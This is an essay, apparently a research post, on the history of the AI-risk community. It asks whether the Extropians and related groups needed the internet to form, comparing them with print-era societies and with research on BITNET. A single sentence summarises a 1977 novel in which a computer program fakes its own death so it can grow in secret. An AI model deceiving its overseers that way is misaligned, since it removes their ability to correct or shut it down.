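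The L5 Society, which Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel founded in Arizona in 1975, campaigned for the space colonies proposed by the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill. It was named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could keep its position relative to the Earth and the Moon, and its founders said they would disband it at a mass meeting there. The society gained thousands of members through a newsletter, local chapters and conferences. In 1980 members lobbied the Senate against a treaty that would have made the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind". The United States never ratified the treaty, which aerospace companies also opposed. In 1987 the society merged with another group to form the National Space Society, which is still active.

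Eric Drexler worked on O'Neill's ideas as a student and was active in the L5 Society. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to nanotechnology, along with terms such as "assembler", a machine that builds things atom by atom, and "grey goo", what would result if such machines copied themselves out of control. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for the technology. The institute published a newsletter, and in 1989 it held the first of a series of conferences that brought the newsletter's readers together with working scientists.

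The Foresight Institute was probably the closest print-era model for later groups concerned with AI. It argued about the dangers of a machine that nobody could yet build, and it worked outside the universities while courting people inside them. Yudkowsky discussed founding the Singularity Institute at one of its gatherings in 2000.

### The hinge: *Extropy* magazine

Henson also wrote for *Extropy*, the magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. Sources usually give its first print run as 50 copies, and More confirmed that figure in a June 2001 message. He recalled that he and Morrow had photocopied the magazine and given the copies to whoever would take them. He contrasted this with the launch of the technology magazine *Wired*, which had advertised on the sides of buses.

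*Extropy* reached 17 issues by 1996. Reboil's wiki page *Extropy* lists the contents of all but the first. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology, contributed six articles, and the digital-contracts pioneer Nick Szabo contributed four. Hal Finney explained electronic cash, and the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote about life in cyberspace. Hanson appears five times. His "If Uploads Come First" dealt with a future in which brain emulation arrives before AI, a scenario he defended against Yudkowsky in 2008.

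*Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017) mentions articles on AI "featuring Eliezer", but Yudkowsky's name is not on Reboil's list, and no title on the list refers to AI as a danger. The magazine ran a seven-part introduction to neural networks and treated them as an opportunity.

Its vocabulary was partly borrowed too. "Extropy", the opposite of entropy, or disorder, had appeared in a *Star Trek* novel in 1983, according to Cordeiro's *The Principles of Extropy*. The magazine ran a regular column of new words, and the group coined "cryocrastination" for putting off signing up to have one's body frozen. Many members came through cryonics. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995) met one who built props for *Star Trek* and had signed up for cryonics after a car crash. McClellan counted about 360 paying members and another 500 on the mailing list.

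The table sets *Extropy* beside the earlier networks. The waiting times are for replies that the whole group could read, and most are rough.

| Network | Shared words | Recruits | Wait for a reply | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy Amateur Press Association | egoboo, minac | Up to 65 members | Three months | The association |
| German rocket society | Raumschiffahrt | Over 1,000 at its peak | A month or more, until its journal closed | No society, but engineers for the V-2 |
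| American rocket society | astronautics | About 400 by 1940 | One or two months | Part of a large professional body |
| British rocket society | astronautics | 15 founders | Months | The society |
| General semantics | map, territory | Fans, teachers, some academics | Months | An institute |
| Dianetics | engram, auditor | Readers of *Astounding*, then the public | Months in print, none in a session | A church |
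| L5 Society | L5, space settlement | Thousands | A month or more | The National Space Society |
| Foresight Institute | assembler, grey goo | Readers of Drexler's book | Months | The institute |
| *Extropy* | extropy, cryocrastination | About 360 paying members in 1995 | Six months on average | The Extropy Institute and its e-mail list |

These groups founded lasting organisations even though replies were slow. The one clear exception was the German society, which lost its journal and then its best engineers. Nearly all the groups required members to contribute money or a minimum number of pages, and nearly all found ways for members to meet.

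As a printed magazine, *Extropy* also had an editor. An issue from 1993 had 47 pages, according to Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, so a reader could finish it in an evening or two. At its later average of 45 messages a day, the e-mail list would have produced about 8,000 messages in the six months between two issues. The editor could also print a question together with its answer, as issue 13 did with "Two Questions for Extropians" by the science-fiction writer Charles Platt and More's response. But readers depended on More's choices, and a printed mistake could go uncorrected for months. On the e-mail list, by contrast, a subscriber corrected More in March 2000 when he gave the wrong year for the first issue, and More thanked him the same day.

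The magazine survived better than the list's early e-mails. Most messages from before July 1996 are inaccessible, but people kept copies of the magazine. By 2017 the Extropy Institute's website was slow and broken, and Deku-shrub had to piece together the early issues from other sources. A LessWrong user, Phil Goetz, then scanned seven issues and estimated that only the second was still missing. Another user who asked for the scans was still waiting three months later, and Goetz eventually explained that he checked his messages on the site about once a year.

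In March 1997, the magazine *Extropy* was about to move to the web, starting with issue 18, due that July. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) offered back issues 1 to 16 at $7 each and issue 17 at $5, with 10% off orders of ten or more, so the full set cost $105.30. Membership cost $30 a year in the United States and included a newsletter and conference discounts. People could join the e-mail list, which More called the institute's most popular service, by sending one line in an e-mail.

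The move did not go as More had hoped. By 2001 he was referring to "the fateful issue #17" as the point where the magazine had stopped. He thought relaunching it would take enough money to pay writers and a staff to chase distributors for payment, a job he had hated. Far more people had heard of the Extropians' ideas by then, and many had signed up for a free electronic membership, but the number of paying members had never returned to the level it reached while the magazine was coming out.

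## Could the community have formed without the internet?

The Extropians had a magazine and an institute before they opened their e-mail list in 1991, so part of the community had already formed offline. People who credit the internet with the rest may mean that amateurs could never have built a community around the danger of AI through print, the post and meetings. Or they may be making the weaker claim that amateurs would have built one anyway, but later, with fewer members and slower arguments.

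Both claims compare paper with cheap electronic messages, which people could also send without the internet. Starr Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff described discussion by computer in their 1978 book *The Network Nation*. In its preface, as Belson (1994) recalls in *The Network Nation Revisited*, they asked readers to imagine reading the newspaper on a home terminal over breakfast in 1994. In France, hackers introduced messaging on Minitel, a national network whose designers had not expected messaging to catch on. Feenberg, in *Building a Global Network*, reports that at one point messages brought in nearly half of the system's revenue. Without the internet, the Extropians could probably have run their list on another network.

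### What a day's messages would have cost

In the late 1990s, mailing a letter within the United States cost 32 cents for the first ounce and 23 cents for each additional ounce, and photocopies cost about 5 cents a page. Suppose the Extropians list has 500 readers, as it did in 1995, and carries 45 messages a day, its later average, with each message filling half a page.

If every writer posts a copy of every message to every reader, 45 × 500 = 22,500 letters go out each day. At 37 cents each for the copy and the stamp, they cost $8,325. A central mailer, like those in the fan associations, could put a whole day's messages in one envelope. That takes 23 pages on 12 sheets, so each reader's copy costs

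23 × $0.05 + $0.78 = $1.93

A weekly parcel is a little cheaper, because it costs only $3 to post. The e-mail costs in the table are based on everyone paying $20 a month for internet access, a common price from about 1996.

| Method | Cost per day for 500 readers | Cost per year for each reader |
|---|---|---|
| A separate letter for each message | $8,325 | $6,077 |
| One envelope a day from a central mailer | $965 | $704 |
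| One parcel a week from a central mailer | $779 | $567 |
| E-mail | $329 | $240 |

The message length and photocopy price are rough guesses, and a commercial printer would charge less. At a penny a page, the daily envelope would still cost each reader about $369 a year. The e-mail figure leaves out the computer, which could easily cost more than $1,000, but many subscribers had free access through a university or an employer.

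For someone who bought internet access only to read the Extropians, e-mail cost about a third as much as the daily envelope. That is a big saving, but hardly enough to determine whether the community could form. The cost of adding a reader differed much more. Anyone who already had e-mail could join at no cost to themselves or the other subscribers, whereas a 501st reader of the daily envelope would have cost somebody another $704 a year. This is why print groups charge dues, limit their numbers or appoint an editor to cut the text.

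Members of a print group would have written less than the 45 messages a day posted to the Extropians list, and most of the list's arguments would never have taken place. Losing some of them, such as the ones about gun laws, might not have mattered to the Extropians.

Replies would also have been slower, though not as slow as in the fan associations' quarterly bundles. Even with a daily envelope, a letter might take two days to reach the mailer, a day to be copied and two days to reach the readers. At that rate, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's five messages of December 1998 would have taken nearly three weeks.

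### Finding a few people in a million

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, suggested that some groups might never have reached critical mass while distance diluted them to "a few parts per million". If two people in a million care about superhuman machines, a city of 5 million has ten of them, enough for a club. Someone in a town of 100,000 can expect to find 0.2 others there. The chance of finding at least one is

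1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup> ≈ 18 percent

If one person in 500,000 were interested in AI risk, a population of 300 million would include about 600 of them, enough to form a community if they could find one another. Magazines could also connect them, as the letter columns in Hugo Gernsback's magazines did for science fiction fans. But readers had to buy the right issue, and the editor had to print the letter writers' addresses. Someone who becomes interested five years later can still read the public archive of a mailing list or blog.

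The Extropians' archive was hard to find. In 2012 Muehlhauser posted a copy of the messages with his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Wei Dai then noticed that the original site blocked search engines from indexing it, so none of the messages appeared in Google, and he put up another copy that could be indexed. Until then, a stranger searching for the dangers of superintelligence would probably not have come across the 1998 debate, so the archive mainly helped people who already knew about the list.

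### What computer networks did to research

*Invisible Colleges and Information Transfer* (Cronin, 1982) reviewed the research on invisible colleges and discussed how new communications technology was likely to affect personal networks. Few scientists could have tested such predictions then. BITNET, an early network that offered American universities e-mail, mailing lists and file transfer, had only three member institutions at the end of 1981, but 225 by 1990.

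Because universities joined BITNET in different years, economists could later measure its effects. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, collected 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals for the years 1981 to 1991. They took all 36,315 possible pairs of 270 American universities and recorded, for each year, whether people at both had written a paper together. Leaving out some controls for each university's research, their equation was

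y<sub>ijt</sub> = φ<sub>ij</sub> + μ<sub>t</sub> + βB<sub>ijt</sub>

Here y is 1 if universities i and j wrote a joint paper in year t, and 0 otherwise. φ covers anything permanent about the pair, such as the distance between them, and μ covers anything that changed everywhere that year, such as a general rise in joint work. B is 1 once both universities have BITNET, so β measures how much more often they write joint papers from then on.

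Joint papers increased by about 40 percent after both universities had joined the network. They were rare to begin with, since only about 13 pairs in 10,000 published together in an average year. The timing suggests that the network caused the increase. Joint work did not increase before the connection or when only one university had joined. It began to rise the year after both had joined and rose substantially in the second and third years.

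Agrawal and Goldfarb also sorted the universities into three equal groups by federal research funding. Joint work between the top and middle groups rose by 133 percent, with the largest increase between neighbours such as MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area. Pairs that included a university from the bottom group showed no clear gain. In a sample of 163 joint projects, many of the researchers had previously worked at the same institution, often as professor and student.

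This evidence favours the weak claim. Engineers already collaborated by telephone, post and travel, and BITNET increased that collaboration most among people who could easily meet. Agrawal and Goldfarb could not fully rule out that some universities joined because their staff already wanted to collaborate. Personal computers and better typesetting software were also spreading in the same years.

The result is harder to apply to amateurs. The bottom group of universities were the closest to outsiders in the study, and the network did not measurably help them. But their staff rarely published in these journals with or without BITNET. Amateurs also had no grants, conferences or former supervisors to rely on, so e-mail may have mattered more to them than to professors.

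A patent study gives more support to the idea that networks create new ties. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, used the same staggered spread of BITNET and found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after their university joined. Most of the effect came from teams whose members had not invented anything together before.

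Walsh and Bayma (1996) interviewed 67 scientists in four fields for *Computer-Networks and Scientific Work* and found that each field used computer networks differently. Particle physicists, who work in closely linked teams spread over many places, used them heavily. Experimental biologists, whose groups are more independent, used them less. Mathematicians used them for informal talk, while chemists, who have closer ties to industry, tended to keep to formal uses. By this reasoning, the early writers on AI risk were very well suited to e-mail, because they lived far apart and had no commercial interests.

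In *The Virtual College* (1996), which draws on interviews in four fields, Walsh and Bayma found signs that computer networks were leading to new patterns of collaboration and affecting scientists on the periphery, though much depended on the kind of access people had. For *Connecting minds* (2000), Walsh, Kucker and colleagues surveyed 333 scientists in four disciplines. The scientists used e-mail mostly to coordinate work, and its biggest effect was to help integrate them into professional networks.

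Most of this research dates from the first half of the 1990s and concerns scientists in the United States, as Barjak (2006) points out in *The Role of the Internet*. It also covers people who could be drawn into an existing profession, whereas the members of SL4 had to create their own.

### When cheap contact narrows a group

Easier communication can make a group both larger and narrower. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson showed this with a model in which people have time for only a few contacts, however many they can reach. In their example, twelve people with three kinds of interest form small mixed groups when distance limits them to their neighbours. If they can all reach one another and prefer people like themselves, they regroup by interest.

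In this example, the separation between communities rises from 0.35 to 1, on a scale where 0 means everyone belongs to every community and 1 means no two communities share a member. The average similarity between what any two people know falls from 0.77 to 0.27, where 1 means they have the same mix of knowledge.

Even a mild preference for one's own kind greatly increases separation. In another example, each person has two contacts and can reach everyone. Separation is 0.49 if people have no preference, 0.84 if they all reserve one contact for someone of their own kind, and 1 if they reserve both. When people want more variety than their neighbourhood offers, the network instead reduces separation by helping them find it.

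The model is algebraic and uses no data, but the lists and blogs provide an example of each outcome. Yudkowsky could leave a list where people argued about soya and Kosovo and start SL4, where nobody would question whether a Singularity was possible. Hanson wanted variety, and used the same technology to bring together economists, philosophers and programmers he could hardly have found in one town.

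Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also expected groups to divide by quality. They quoted the publisher of an electronic newsletter, who thought a valuable discussion had to exclude people without valuable knowledge and that beginners could have their own groups. Max More proposed something similar for the Extropians in 1998. A community that depended on print and local clubs would probably have been smaller than the one on the lists, but it might have heard more from people who thought its worries were silly.

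### Good's association

Good's call for an association offers a rough test of the strong claim that the community could not have formed without the internet. The call appeared in print, and nobody answered it for about two decades. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected an ultra-intelligent machine within a few decades. The association may have failed to form for lack of a medium, members, money or a reason for people to worry.

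Such a community could have used the mail. When Good's article appeared, science-fiction fans had been running postal associations for more than thirty years, and the L5 Society began only five years later.

But Good had published his proposal where few likely members would see it. It appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, in a survey that also covered the prehistory of computing, thirteen generations of computers (five of them still to come) and a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. The survey became briefly famous because Good had let slip some details of his secret wartime work with Alan Turing, but apparently no article cited its discussion of superhuman machines until 2012.

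Lack of money was not the obstacle either, because the kind of association Good had in mind would have needed little more than postage and someone willing to answer letters.

Potential members were scarcer in earlier decades. Muehlhauser's timeline, which he calls incomplete, has eleven entries from 1947 to 1993, or about one every four or five years. In 1947 the novelist Jack Williamson wrote of machines that protect people by interfering in every part of their lives. Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that rival states would have to hand their decisions to machines or submit to states that had done so. In a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan, a program fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

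A keen reader of science fiction in the 1970s could have come across most of the main arguments. But the people who made these arguments wrote for different audiences, and nothing in the timeline suggests that they formed a group. Good and Turing had worked together and no group came of it, so a lack of contact was not the only obstacle.

The lack of a clear reason to worry may have mattered most. Good's best-known paper, published in 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultra-intelligent machine early. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the paper almost always omit this sentence. Good later decided that "extinction" should replace "survival", but in 1970 a reader he had persuaded might as easily have tried to build the machine. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec admitted that intelligent machines threatened human existence and still thought that people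 had little choice but to rush ahead, because only a more capable culture could survive asteroids, plagues and the death of the Sun.

People joined rocket societies decades before anyone reached the Moon, so a distant goal need not put people off. But those members were working towards something they badly wanted to see. An association for preventing a machine that nobody could build yet would have had nothing comparable to offer. The Extropians attracted people with the prospect of longer lives and space travel, and some of them later began to worry about AI.

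The failure of Good's proposal is therefore weak evidence for the strong claim, since a medium was available and other things were missing. It doesn't refute the claim either, because a medium also affects how many members a group can find. If only two people in a million were ready to worry about AI in 1970, print may have been too slow to bring them together.

### Rival explanations

Faster computers are the most obvious alternative explanation for the community's appearance in the 1990s. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about 33,000-fold between 1970 and 2000. A machine cleverer than people must have seemed less absurd to someone who had watched that growth. But the same cheap chips put e-mail into homes and offices, so the two causes arrived together and we can't separate them by dates alone. Faster computers also don't explain why the discussion grew among amateurs,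 since AI professors had better machines than the Extropians.

Vinge and Drexler gave the Extropians much of their subject. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) warned that both thinking machines and self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. In 1993 Vinge connected some scattered earlier ideas, citing Good's ultraintelligent machine and a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs. Drexler made his case in a printed book and Vinge first made his at a symposium, so neither needed a mailing list. But in the five years between Drexler's book and the opening of the Extropians' list, his readers organised around nanotechnology rather than his warning about AI.

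Wealthy donors arrived too late to explain how the community formed. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began to support the Singularity Institute in the mid-2000s, when SL4 was already in decline. Donors help to explain why the institute survived long enough to hire researchers, but many of them owed their wealth to the internet, so they are a weak alternative explanation. Thiel's money came from online payments and Jaan Tallinn's from Skype, and Brian Atkins, who helped to found and fund the institute in 2000, was an internet entrepreneur.

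The community also depended on individual founders, some of whom needed the internet more than others. Hanson and Finney were writing for *Extropy* on paper. Bostrom was training as a philosopher and could have published his arguments in journals, as he later did. Yudkowsky had no degree, and his first widely read essay on the Singularity was a web page. Without the internet, he might have become a prolific letter-writer or a science-fiction author. It seems unlikely that an editor in 1998 would have printed his side of the argument with Bostrom in full, and even less likely that one would have printed an essay by him every day for two years.

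### Groups that managed without e-mail

The strong claim also has to account for the rocket societies and the other print groups that built lasting organisations without any computer network.

Some of the future Extropians also had a local circle. In the 1980s a group of programmers in California gathered around Project Xanadu, Ted Nelson's plan for a worldwide library of linked documents. Mark Miller, one of its leading programmers, wrote papers with Drexler on software in which programs trade computing resources as if in a market. Hanson, who had moved to Silicon Valley, spent time with the group. They could argue in person and did not need a mailing list to find one another.

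The community did need Silicon Valley, but Sandberg lived in Sweden, Bostrom was studying in London by the late 1990s, and Yudkowsky was a teenager when he joined the list, so none of them could have dropped in. The Xanadu programmers had so little faith in paper that they spent years trying to replace it.

These cases make it very unlikely that a community interested in superhuman machines needed the internet to form, because one was already forming in California and in the pages of *Extropy*. They are weaker evidence about a community worried by such machines, because the argument that the machines would be dangerous by default developed in mailing list debates among people in different countries. Bostrom might still have made that argument alone in a journal, and a few philosophers might have answered. It seems much less likely that the argument would have reached thousands of readers,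 some of whom became donors and researchers, without the lists and blogs.

### What the archives could settle

Good's correspondence from the 1970s would be the most direct evidence. If strangers wrote to him asking to join, and the effort collapsed because nobody could afford to print and post a newsletter, the strong claim that the community needed the internet would look much better. If nobody wrote, the problem was a lack of interest. A few people may also have exchanged letters about the danger for years, in which case a small invisible college existed by post and historians have missed it.

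Readers' letters to the Foresight Institute from 1986 to 1991 could show whether anyone took up Drexler's warning about thinking machines before there was a mailing list to discuss it on. Serious debate in the letters would suggest that the lists sped up a discussion that had already begun.

The Extropians' private messages from before July 1996 would help most in testing the weak claim. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes getting permission from everyone involved as nearly impossible. But Max More said in 1999 that he had kept practically everything, and a researcher would need only a record of who joined, when, where they lived and how they had heard of the list. If most of the people who later argued about AI had come through the magazine, cryonics or Foresight meetings, the list gave an existing group a faster way to talk. If most were strangers from places where nobody else read *Extropy*,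 the list created the group.
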